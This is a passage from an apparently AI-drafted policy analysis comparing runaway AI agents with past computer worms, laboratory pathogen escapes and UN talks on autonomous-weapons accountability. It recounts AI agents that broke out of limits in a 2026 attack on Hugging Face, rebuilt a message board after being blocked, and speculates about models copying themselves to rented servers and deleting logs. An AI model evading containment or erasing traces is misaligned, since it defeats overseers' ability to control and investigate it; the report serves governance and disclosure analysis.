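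In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 hospital trusts, and hospitals canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the spread within a day by triggering the worm's built-in off switch, at first without realizing it. The hackers collected only about $140,000 and had no good way to tell which victims had paid. Some researchers therefore suspected that the worm had escaped before it was finished, which would make WannaCry the only one of the four whose release was itself an accident.

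NotPetya followed six weeks later. Hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, hid it in an update to a tax program that many Ukrainian companies used, and released it on the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day. It also demanded a ransom, but paying did not help, because the hackers had built it to destroy data. Using a Ukrainian tax program limited the spread to some extent, and CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)* puts Ukraine's share of the affected systems at 80%. However, NotPetya also spread to foreign companies that had linked their Ukrainian offices to their networks elsewhere. It shut down container terminals of the Danish shipping company Maersk and crippled the American drug maker Merck. Maersk said it had to spend up to $300 million on new computers, according to Fortune (2018).

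NotPetya also hit Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer. Moscow denied the attack and pointed to the infected Russian computers. A government is unlikely to attack its own oil company on purpose, so these infections are decent evidence that the worm spread further than the GRU wanted, but little evidence of who released it.

In at least three of the four cases, someone chose to release the worm, though much of the harm to outsiders was probably unintended. That choice makes worms easier to deter than the AI break-ins of 2026. A threat could have stopped Morris from starting his program, and a credible warning about damage outside Ukraine might have led the GRU to choose a different weapon. Once the worm was out, a threat could only affect the cleanup, which Morris wanted to do but couldn't.

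### What "knowingly" excludes

In 2015, experts appointed by 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and Israel, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Their report to the United Nations (2015) calls the norms voluntary and non-binding. Three of them matter most for programs that spread:

- States should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology.
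- They should not conduct or knowingly support activity that violates their obligations under international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its services to the public.
- They should respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to reduce malicious activity coming from their own territory.

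A second group of experts explained the norms in its 2021 report to the United Nations. It read the norm on territory as applying once a state is aware of a wrongful act or has received a notice in good faith. The state should then take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end the activity. The experts did not expect states to monitor everything on their networks. "Knowingly" therefore excludes a government that did not know about the activity, and apparently also one that could easily have found out but didn't look. The norm is thus weaker than due diligence can be in general law, even though UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023) derives it from that principle.

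If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory without the government's knowledge, the norm is that the US government would be expected to act only after the escape. Under the 2021 report, the victim should notify the state where the activity comes from, and that state should acknowledge the notice and help find out what happened. Acknowledging a notice doesn't mean agreeing with it, and the origin of an attack doesn't by itself make the state responsible. Both provisions are sensible because they make it less risky for a government to respond.

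The wording fits accidents less well. An agent that shuts down a foreign hospital by mistake has not intentionally damaged anything, although "otherwise impairs" might cover it. The norm on requests for help refers to "malicious" acts. Strictly speaking, only states can commit internationally wrongful acts. The 2021 experts clearly wanted governments to act against private hackers too, but a company that loses control of an agent isn't using anyone's territory to commit an offense. A reluctant government could use any of these terms as an excuse not to act. It would be better to answer every serious request for help, since a hospital whose computers are failing can't know at first whether someone caused the failure on purpose.

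The norms did not stop NotPetya, which disrupted banks, airports and power companies in Ukraine two years after a Russian expert agreed to them. The norms are still voluntary. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes how UN members agreed by consensus in July 2025 to set up the first permanent UN forum on the subject. This Global Mechanism held its first full session from 20 to 24 July 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists meetings of the mechanism's working groups for 7 to 11 December.

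The July session opened on the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, the Netherlands warned that AI agents were accelerating existing cyber threats. New Zealand wanted the forum to discuss only what AI means for cybersecurity and to leave AI governance to other UN bodies. An agent that attacks without instructions is a problem for both cybersecurity and AI governance, so the forum and the other bodies could easily leave it to each other.

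Russia called for legally binding agreements at the session, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The chair promised to keep deciding by consensus, so any government that objects can hold up a binding rule, which makes one unlikely soon.

### Blaming Russia without naming the rule

Britain publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on 15 February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. The White House did the same within hours, as Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported. Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Ukraine, Denmark, Lithuania and Estonia also accused Russia, and Norway, Latvia, Sweden and Finland issued statements of support. It was the largest coordinated accusation of its kind up to then.

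The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised "international consequences". An official who was asked what these would be said, "We are not going to forecast our moves" (Government Executive, *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack*, 2018). The consequences came slowly. The United States imposed economic sanctions in March 2018, in a package that also punished Russia for interfering in the 2016 election. The European Union sanctioned members of the GRU's hacking group in July 2020, and American prosecutors indicted six GRU officers that October, though Russia is very unlikely to hand them over.

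Companies and their insurers bore the losses, and Russia paid nothing. Merck and the food company Mondelēz both filed claims, which their insurers refused because the policies excluded warlike acts by governments. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp recount that a court sided with Merck in 2021, holding that the exclusion covered only traditional warfare, and that Mondelēz settled the following year. Several governments had blamed Russia for the attack without calling it warlike.

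The accusing governments never settled which rule Russia had broken. Only Estonia, and later the EU, directly mentioned international law. Britain complained of Russia's disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty, but three months later its attorney general denied that international law contains a specific rule on sovereignty for cyber operations.

According to ICDS (2018), an Estonian research center, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt thought that malware that destroys data violates the sovereignty of the countries where it does so. The R Street Institute's *How should international law treat cyberattacks like WannaCry?* describes a broader reading of international law, under which WannaCry and NotPetya might count as uses of force although they caused no significant physical damage.

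The laws of war fit unintended spread better. In CyberScoop's *Tallinn Manual author*, which treats Russian responsibility only as a possibility, the lawyer Jeffrey Biller pointed out that these laws forbid weapons that nobody can aim properly. He compared the worm attack to trying to bomb a hospital and missing, which is still a war crime. On this view, foreseeable harm can matter even if the attacker didn't want it. But the laws of war apply only in armed conflict, such as the one between Russia and Ukraine, so they would not cover a company's runaway agent in peacetime.

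A Just Security article about a later Russian cyberattack, on Georgia, argued that if the accusers don't name the rule Russia broke, they can hardly hold it legally responsible or demand in legal terms that it stop. But leaving the rule unnamed has advantages for the accusers. Schmitt (2020) observes in *Taming the Lawless Void* that governments interpret the law to keep as many responses open as possible. The accusers may also have wanted to protect their own operations, since a rule strict enough to prohibit NotPetya would probably prohibit Stuxnet too.

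In *Attribution of Cyber Operations*, Mikanagi and Mačák study the American case against Park Jin Hyok, one of the North Koreans charged over WannaCry, and expect an international tribunal to test such accusations eventually.

The accusations and sanctions do not appear to have deterred Russia. In July 2026 the EU imposed new sanctions on people and companies that had supported Russian cyberattacks. EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026) also warned that governments which tolerate or encourage private hackers increase the risk of "uncontrolled spillover effects". At the UN session that month, Ukraine made a more modest claim for public accusations and sanctions, calling them a joint protest against malicious behavior, according to the United Nations transcript of the closing day. The measures against Russia were fairly successful as a protest, but they were a small penalty compared with $10 billion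 in damage and came up to three years late.

### Making uncontrolled spread the offense

Another approach is to forbid the release of programs that nobody can contain, whatever the attacker intended. In *Responsible Cyber Offense*, Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021) assume that governments will keep hacking each other. They argue that Russia and China won't give up a useful method without reason to think that the United States will too, but that all three might accept mutual limits on techniques that do needless damage.

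Adams and colleagues compare two spying campaigns. Russian hackers gained access to thousands of organizations through the software company SolarWinds, but disabled nearly all of their back doors without using them. Chinese hackers broke into every vulnerable Microsoft Exchange server they could find and left the back doors open to criminals. Adams and colleagues consider the first campaign fairly responsible by comparison, though most Americans did not see it that way.

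Under the proposal, a government may use a worm if it sets clear boundaries on where the worm can go, makes it check its surroundings so that it doesn't act against prohibited targets, and can stop it at any time. Governments should also test their tools before use and keep records of what their hackers do. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, counts six norms in the proposal and notes that governments still have no agreed standard for telling responsible cyberattacks from irresponsible ones.

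The great advantage of such a rule is that investigators don't have to prove intent. They can examine a captured worm for boundaries and a way to stop it, whether or not the GRU meant NotPetya to hit Maersk. Morris and NotPetya would clearly fail. WannaCry had an off switch, but it attacked hospitals indiscriminately and a stranger had to stop it. Stuxnet is a harder case because its makers limited the damage well but did a poor job of limiting the spread. It would probably fail too under the proposal, but a government might reasonably care more about the damage.

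One objection is that the rule amounts to instructions for acceptable attacks. An off switch would do little to reassure Iran about a worm in its nuclear plant. Governments that shelter criminal hackers may also see no reason to limit the damage. Adams and colleagues admit this, but hope these governments will change their minds for fear of escalation and of alienating other countries. The damage to Rosneft suggests a more selfish reason for restraint, since a worm without boundaries can also harm the country that released it.

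The proposal's claim that a smarter worm is almost always a safer one applies poorly to AI. It made sense in 2021, when "smarter" meant that programmers had added more checks. An AI agent has to interpret its limits and may not respect them, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. Limits that people enforce from outside, such as a closed network, therefore protect better than limits the agent applies to itself, though the agents in that attack got around some of the outside limits too.

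### Spread without a release

The maker of a worm chooses when to release it and can change his mind until then, but OpenAI's staff had no such moment of choice before the attack on Hugging Face. If one of the agents had gone on to copy itself around the world, an investigator would have found no decision to release it, only ordinary decisions such as reducing the safeguards, starting the test and letting it continue after an alert.

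The ruling against Morris would be of little use in such a case, because it rested on his intent to enter other people's computers, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended that. The nearest equivalent to releasing a worm is deciding to run a capable agent where it might escape, which is far more common. Morris could have obeyed a ban on worms by doing nothing, but a company would have to give up much of its business to obey a ban on running agents that might escape, unless the rule specified which agents it covers and which precautions it requires.

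Stopping the spread would also be different. Every copy of WannaCry followed the same instructions, so one researcher could halt most of them at once. AI agents can react when someone blocks them. After OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that its agents had knocked out, the agents had a new message board within days. But WannaCry could run on any office computer with the flaw, while the most capable AI models need expensive hardware that relatively few companies rent out. Those companies could search for a runaway model and switch it off, so a quick request for help is more likely to work against an AI agent than it was against a worm. This advantage will shrink as smaller models become more capable.

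When a person deliberately tells an AI agent to spread, as Air and colleagues did in their tests, the comparison with worms is nearly exact. A government that released such an agent against a rival would have made all three decisions, and it would have less excuse than Morris, who had no earlier disaster to learn from. The same demand for boundaries and a working way to stop the program would apply to that government. An agent that spreads without anyone releasing it is more like a virus that escapes from a laboratory.

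## Laboratory escapes and the concealment of pathogen accidents

A dangerous microbe can escape from a laboratory by accident, but officials who learn of the escape choose whether to tell doctors, the public and other governments. Governments have faced this choice after laboratory accidents since the 1970s, and in one case telling the truth would have exposed a secret weapons program.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

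In 1979 the Soviet military ran a microbiology facility called Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people east of Moscow. It produced anthrax, a bacterium whose spores can kill people who inhale them. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), people involved in the Soviet program later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a critical filter in a vent, letting spores blow out over the city.

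People began to fall ill on 4 April, and laboratory tests confirmed anthrax a week later. Health workers gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated most of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Meanwhile, posters and newspapers warned residents about uninspected meat, and police shot stray dogs. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records.

Word reached the West in October 1979 through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts reviewed satellite images and intercepted messages from that spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. The Soviet government insisted that people had eaten tainted meat, and the Soviet news agency Tass called the American suspicions "A Germ of Lying". In March 1980 the United States proposed confidential talks between medical and veterinary specialists from the two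 countries, but the Soviet Union kept foreign investigators out of the city.

The cover story was fairly good. Anthrax was common in the region's livestock, and animals south of the city really had died of it. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Soviet doctors visiting the United States described 96 cases. They said that 79 people had caught anthrax from eating meat and 64 of them had died, while the other 17 had caught it through the skin and survived. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had once asked to examine the evidence, called this account "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax.

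Boris Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. In February 1992, as Russia's president, he told President George H. W. Bush that the outbreak had come from an accident at a biological weapons facility, and in May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted the military's responsibility. He gave few details, and the head of his committee on biological disarmament doubted him.

The proof came from Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They visited the city in 1992 and 1993. Hospital records were missing, so they used gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families, and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate relatives. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

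For 66 of the 77 victims (the matching number is a coincidence), the investigators knew the home and workplace, and they worked out where each person had probably spent the daytime in the week of 2 April. They placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about 4 kilometers long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended military reserve classes at a base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that Monday but hardly ever during the rest of the month. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. Tainted meat would not explain why people fell ill in a line parallel to the wind.

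Meselson and colleagues could date and locate the leak, but they could not determine what work Compound 19 had been doing. They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount consistent with defensive research. American weapons experts thought the estimate was absurdly low and argued that pounds had escaped. The case that the facility was making weapons therefore depends less on the mapping of the leak than on statements by Yeltsin and former insiders such as Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet program who defected.

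The dates in the study also suggest that earlier disclosure might have saved lives. The first recorded symptoms came two days after the leak and the first dated death on 8 April. At least 41 of the 66 victims died after 11 April, the day of the laboratory confirmation. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that senior officers learned of the accident but nobody informed the city's officials. If so, a phone call on the day of the leak might have brought antibiotics to people in the strip before any of them felt ill.

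### An accident that would have exposed a crime

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents except for peaceful or protective purposes, such as work on vaccines. It does not prohibit accidents. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by running a secret weapons program, and would have been breaking it even if the filter had been in place and nothing had leaked. The leak killed Soviet citizens on Soviet territory, so other states had little damage to claim compensation for.

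Even if Moscow had admitted the leak and blamed vaccine research, it would have faced questions it could not answer honestly. Foreign experts would have wanted to see the vent and find out how much anthrax had been behind it. American military intelligence was already arguing in March 1980 that a large release would contradict any claim of peaceful medical research. In the early 1990s, officials at the facility said they had been working on a better vaccine in 1979, though they denied knowing of any escape.

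This is probably the main reason for the cover-up, but a habit of secrecy may have contributed. The Soviet Union also hid the 1957 explosion at its Mayak nuclear plant for three decades, although no treaty forbade what the plant was doing.

The lie protected the program as well as its managers. Yeltsin said that after the outbreak the KGB's chairman had asked the defense minister to scrap the facilities, but that the laboratories had moved to another region. The Soviet military also set up a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which Wampler and Blanton say could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. American officials first saw it in 1995. In 1998, a Russian general responsible for biological defense was still denying that Compound 19 had caused the outbreak.

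*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes Sverdlovsk as the only well documented accident in a state weapons program since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. One case can show that a banned program gives a government a motive to hide an accident, but not how often governments act on that motive.

### Escapes with no weapons program behind them

Governments disclosed later accidents much faster, though usually in stages. Three of these accidents involved SARS, a severe lung disease that had caused an international epidemic in 2003.

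A 27-year-old researcher in Singapore developed a fever on 26 August 2003. The health ministry reported the case on 9 September, according to *Singapore Reports "New Probable Case" of SARS* (2003), a notice by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By 24 September, Singapore had published the full report of an international investigation that attributed the case to laboratory contamination, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) announcement *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003). In December, an officer at a military research institute in Taiwan caught SARS after cleaning up a leaking waste bag without proper protection. His case also became public that month, so military laboratories do not always conceal accidents.

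Neither man infected anyone else, but an escape in Beijing caused an outbreak. A graduate student worked at the National Institute of Virology from 7 to 22 March 2004, according to CDC's *Four Possible SARS Cases Reported in China* (2004), and then fell ill. Her mother, who cared for her, died, and a hospital nurse passed the virus to five more people. China first reported the outbreak on 22 April and closed the laboratory the next day. By the end of April, investigators from WHO and China had entered the institute together, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004).

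That was quick for a government that had concealed the scale of SARS a year earlier, but the disclosure was incomplete. Two other students at the institute had gone to hospital with the virus in February. The joint report on the outbreak omitted them, and officials identified them only in May, through antibody tests. Dhawan and colleagues suspect that the institute had known about these cases and not reported them. A national government that is open about an accident can still give an incomplete account, because it depends on what its laboratories report.

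The accident at Pirbright in southern England involved foot-and-mouth disease, which seldom harms people but spreads fast among cattle, sheep and pigs. The virus escaped in the second half of July 2007, and the government announced the outbreak on 3 August, the day vets confirmed it on a nearby farm. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated anywhere, which pointed to the two laboratories at Pirbright, and they blamed each other. Five weeks later investigators published a report on the site's damaged drains. Contaminated wastewater had leaked from them into the soil, and construction vehicles had picked up the mud. People at the site had known about the damage. The outbreak infected 278 animals and cost an estimated £200 million.

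In the summer of 2019, a state-owned animal vaccine factory in Lanzhou, in northwestern China, used expired disinfectant, and its waste gas carried *Brucella* to a research institute and neighborhoods downwind. The bacterium causes a long, painful fever that is seldom fatal. Doctors found the first infections in November, and by December 181 people at the institute had tested positive. The city's health commission counted 10,528 infections only at the end of November 2020, more than a year after the leak. The authorities revoked the factory's license but have published so little clinical data that the true extent of the outbreak is still uncertain.

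| Escape | Known harm | First public report | Fuller account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | 66 deaths identified | Blamed on meat; foreign press reported a leak after six months | 1992 to 1994 |
| Singapore, 2003 | 1 infection | Two weeks after the first symptoms | Two weeks later |
| Beijing, 2004 | 11 infections, 1 death | About four weeks after the student fell ill | Later that year |
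| Pirbright, 2007 | 278 infected animals | Within three weeks of the escape | Five weeks later |
| Lanzhou, 2019 | 10,528 infections | About four months after the leak | Over a year after the leak |

The influenza strain that spread from China and the Soviet Union in 1977 doesn't belong in this table, because nobody has established how it got out. It closely resembled viruses from 1949 and 1950, and a virus circulating among people for 27 years would have changed much more. It had almost certainly been stored in a laboratory freezer, though its genes don't show which laboratory stored it. Dhawan and colleagues treat it as a laboratory release, but a vaccine trial that went wrong would explain the evidence about as well. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that there had been an accident.

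### Counting escapes

The best-known accidents are a poor guide to how often accidents happen. For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched journals, databases and news reports. They found 309 infections among people who worked or studied in laboratories, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes, 12 of which got beyond the building's containment. Mistakes in procedure caused about 69% of the infections, far more than needle injuries or spills did.

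These are counts, not rates, because nobody knows how many hours people spent handling pathogens. They also depend on voluntary reports. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections, which probably reflects American reporting more than American carelessness. A search like this can also miss many infections. Blacksell and colleagues found three in Canada over 22 years, whereas *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections in six years. Canadian laboratories must report such incidents to the government.

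Most reported accidents are harmless. From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Only 11 involved an infection, and nobody died or infected anyone else. But these sources exclude any accident that a government has successfully hidden, so they can't be used to measure concealment.

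### Rules for reporting an accident

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Under Article V, its members promise to consult one another about problems in applying it. The talks that the United States proposed in 1980 were of this kind, and they show the weakness of consultation, since a government can lie in its answers. Members have since agreed on a procedure for formal meetings under Article V. Cuba used it in 1997 to accuse the United States of spreading a crop pest, and Russia used it in 2022 to complain about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Neither meeting settled the dispute.

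In 1986, while the Sverdlovsk outbreak was still unexplained, the members also agreed to exchange information every year as a confidence-building measure. They declare their high-security laboratories and any unusual outbreaks of disease, and since 1991 they have also declared their vaccine factories and past weapons programs. Honest declarations give other governments a baseline, so an odd outbreak near a declared laboratory looks less suspicious. But nobody checks the forms, there is no penalty for leaving them blank, and in many years fewer than half of the members have sent them in.

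The International Health Regulations are stricter, and they bind nearly every country. WHO's members rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and must then notify WHO within 24 hours if it might become an international emergency. It must share what it knows about an unusual event whatever the cause, including a laboratory accident. WHO may also act on unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them.

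The International Health Regulations give a government 24 hours to notify WHO of a possible international emergency, but the 24 hours begin only when the government has finished its own assessment, so it can delay notification by delaying the assessment. WHO learned of the first cluster of COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019 from a statement on the website of Wuhan's health commission. It asked China for details the next day and received them on 3 January, although the regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. Expert advisers to WHO still consider an animal source the best supported explanation for the pandemic, but in 2025 they said they could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not given them all the information they had asked for. If there was no accident, China's records might have helped to show that, and its refusal to share them has prolonged the suspicion.

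Prompt reporting can also harm the country that reports. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, dozens of countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. The International Health Regulations discourage unnecessary restrictions but can't stop governments from imposing them.

### Whether punishment leads to concealment

The British and Soviet accidents fit the earlier model of penalties badly. In that model, a heavier penalty for an accident makes hiding it more attractive unless the penalty for hiding rises too. If that were the main influence on governments, they would hide the accidents with the heaviest penalties. The British government confirmed a new case of foot-and-mouth even though it knew this would halt exports, and the previous epidemic, in 2001, had cost the economy about $16 billion. The Soviet Union faced no treaty penalty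 for a leak, yet it lied about one for 13 years.

Two other factors explain the difference better: whether the truth would have exposed something worse, which was true only at Sverdlovsk, and how long the secret would have lasted. The farmer and the vet could see the sick cattle on the Surrey farm, whereas the KGB could seize the records of every hospital in Sverdlovsk.

Dhawan and colleagues attribute prompt reporting of animal diseases partly to the threat of trade bans and fines for delay. They contrast this with the health regulations, which carry "no tangible penalties". Exporters lose sales when the disease appears even if their government reports it honestly, but they lose more if the government is caught hiding an outbreak.

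None of this refutes the claim that punishment leads to concealment. A handful of accidents under very different governments is weak evidence, and it excludes the accidents that stayed hidden. Fear of punishment may also matter more to a laboratory director than to a president. It could explain why nobody mentioned the two students in Beijing, or why the numbers from Lanzhou came out so slowly, although no one has shown that it does. The history supports a narrower conclusion, that governments are most likely to hide an accident when reporting it would mean admitting to something else.

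This is a problem for anyone who wants to ban dangerous AI research by treaty. If a state broke the ban in secret and its system escaped, it would have the same reason as Moscow to stay silent, and a harsher penalty for the secret project would strengthen that reason. Dropping the ban would be a poor remedy, since the Soviet program was far more dangerous than the leak. A better remedy is to let a state share only the facts others need to protect themselves, without explaining what it was working on. Other members could promise not to use the warning as evidence of a violation. Foreign intelligence services would still draw their own conclusions, so a state with a great deal to hide might stay silent anyway.

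### Traces that an AI system may not leave

An escaped AI system resembles an escaped pathogen in the ways that matter most for disclosure. Both can copy themselves, both can escape through an ordinary lapse such as a missing filter or a monitor that nobody switched on, and the people responsible usually know first. Delay can do harm in both cases. OpenAI said nothing about the Medicare portal for four weeks, longer than the interval between the Pirbright escape and its announcement.

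A pathogen's escape leaves evidence that is harder to hide than an AI model's escape does, though. After the 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, the Soviet authorities could not hide the graves or which way the wind had blown. Pathologists kept tissue from the victims, and *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* describes how scientists later recovered the bacterium's genome from it. Patients also turn up at hospitals unconnected to the laboratory. A model that copies itself to a rented server makes nobody ill and leaves the original files in place. The copy may do nothing noticeable for months, and the developer can delete the logs that recorded the transfer. A capable system might delete them itself.

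In one respect, an AI model is easier to trace than a pathogen. Investigators who find an unaltered copy can compare it with the original file and identify the model with near certainty. No one has traced the 1977 influenza virus to its source with that much confidence. But investigators must first find a copy, and further training would change the file.

Meselson and colleagues succeeded because the KGB could not get to some of the evidence, such as the weather data they obtained from an archive in Colorado. The nearest equivalents for an AI escape are the billing records of companies that rent out computing power and the traffic logs of network operators. Companies often delete such logs within months, so an investigator who arrived 13 years later, as Meselson did, would probably find nothing.

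## Human responsibility that cannot be passed to a machine

Even if investigators trace a runaway AI system to the laboratory that built it, people there can say that the machine acted on its own. Diplomats have dealt with a similar excuse since 2014, in talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without human involvement. In 2019 they agreed that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Even governments that oppose a treaty on these weapons accept this principle, partly because it does not specify which people are responsible.

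### The principle of 2019

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg, who hosts the podcast *Global Dispatches*, that the talks grew out of a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator. Heyns had warned that autonomous weapons might target civilians.

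A group of government experts drafted most of the eleven principles in 2018, and the member states endorsed all of them in November 2019 (CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, *Final report*, 2019). Under the principle on responsibility, human responsibility for decisions to use weapons "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this across a weapon's entire life cycle. Another principle calls for a responsible chain of human command. A third is that policymakers should not anthropomorphize the technology, which is good advice because a general can partly excuse himself by saying that a drone "decided" to fire.

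The disarmament group Article 36 (2019) wrote that the principle on how people and machines should interact gave little guidance on how to ensure human control and was useful only as a placeholder.

The principle on responsibility has a different weakness. Even if a machine can't be accountable, it doesn't follow that a person is. A bridge can't be accountable either, and bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame. Governments can read the principle in two ways. They can take it as a description of existing law, under which somebody is always responsible already, so no new rules are needed. Or they can take it as an instruction to use autonomous weapons only where somebody would be responsible for the result, which may rule out some weapons. This ambiguity probably helped governments with opposite aims agree on it.

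### Seven years of drafting

The principle hardly developed for some years. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, Russia, the United States and others blocked progress toward binding rules at the CCW's review conference in December 2021. It also reported that the members agreed only to recognize the 2019 principles.

In 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, began a draft that the experts revised for more than two years. Under the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states, parties to a conflict and individuals are responsible at all times for "their decisions with regard to LAWS", the usual abbreviation for these weapons. States would have to prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction, and investigate incidents that might have broken the laws of war. They should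 also train operators, give them an interface they can understand, ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, and keep it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.

This improves on 2019 because it mentions who might answer and what they need in order to do so, but it still doesn't specify how to divide responsibility among them. If a drone bombs a school, the commander and the ministry that bought the drone can each blame the other.

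Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told the experts in March that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over weapons. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed adding two rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects can change use, so a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians when the weapon strikes.

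On 3 September 2026, the chair of a United Nations expert group on emerging technologies removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful weapons from the group's draft text, because some delegations would not accept the word "shall". He also shortened a paragraph, apparently on accountability, to avoid "interfering in internal matters", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. The group adopted the text by consensus the next day. Türkiye joined only on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and was not a step toward a treaty, another United Nations transcript shows.

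### What governments want

At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria, Switzerland, South Africa and Panama said they wanted to start negotiating, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is also an automatic transcript. Austria complained that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and said that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing.

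Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The United States proposed several more years of work on how existing law applies, but it does not dispute human responsibility. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes the American position as leaving accountability with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the weapons. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

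Several military powers took positions in between. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. India wanted more time and warned against stigmatizing new technology. Britain wanted to preserve the consensus. France was open to negotiations but said experts still needed to discuss several subjects, including how to implement accountability in practice. Everyone had agreed on the principle of accountability seven years earlier.

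Governments have been just as hesitant outside the CCW. In February 2026, at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of more than 80 participating countries endorsed a non-binding declaration on keeping people accountable for AI-driven weapons. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed it. The United States and China did not, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*, which relays a Reuters report. In 2024, however, the two had jointly affirmed human control over nuclear launch decisions. Their refusal is weak evidence that they reject accountability. In 2023 the United States wrote its own declaration on responsible military AI, which 54 states have endorsed, according to *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*. Officials at the summit mentioned fear of accepting limits that rivals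 would ignore.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations by the time the CCW's next review conference opened on 16 November. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block a treaty. The conference also had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

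An Associated Press report on WFTV says that after four in the morning on 21 November, the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives the verb as "develop" and explains that some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". The agreement leaves open whether the accord will be binding. The conference's president, Julien Thoeni, called it a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The diplomat's verdict seems about right, because the UN Secretary-General had wanted negotiations to start in 2026, and governments instead got two more years and deliberately vague wording.

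### How there could be nobody to blame

Philosophers had noticed the hole in the logic long before the diplomats adopted their principle. Andreas Matthias named it in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which concerns machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person can predict its behavior well enough and control it.
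2. A machine that changes its own rules through experience will sometimes do things that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.

It follows that nobody is responsible in such cases. Matthias thought societies would have to find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility, because he did not expect them to give up these machines.

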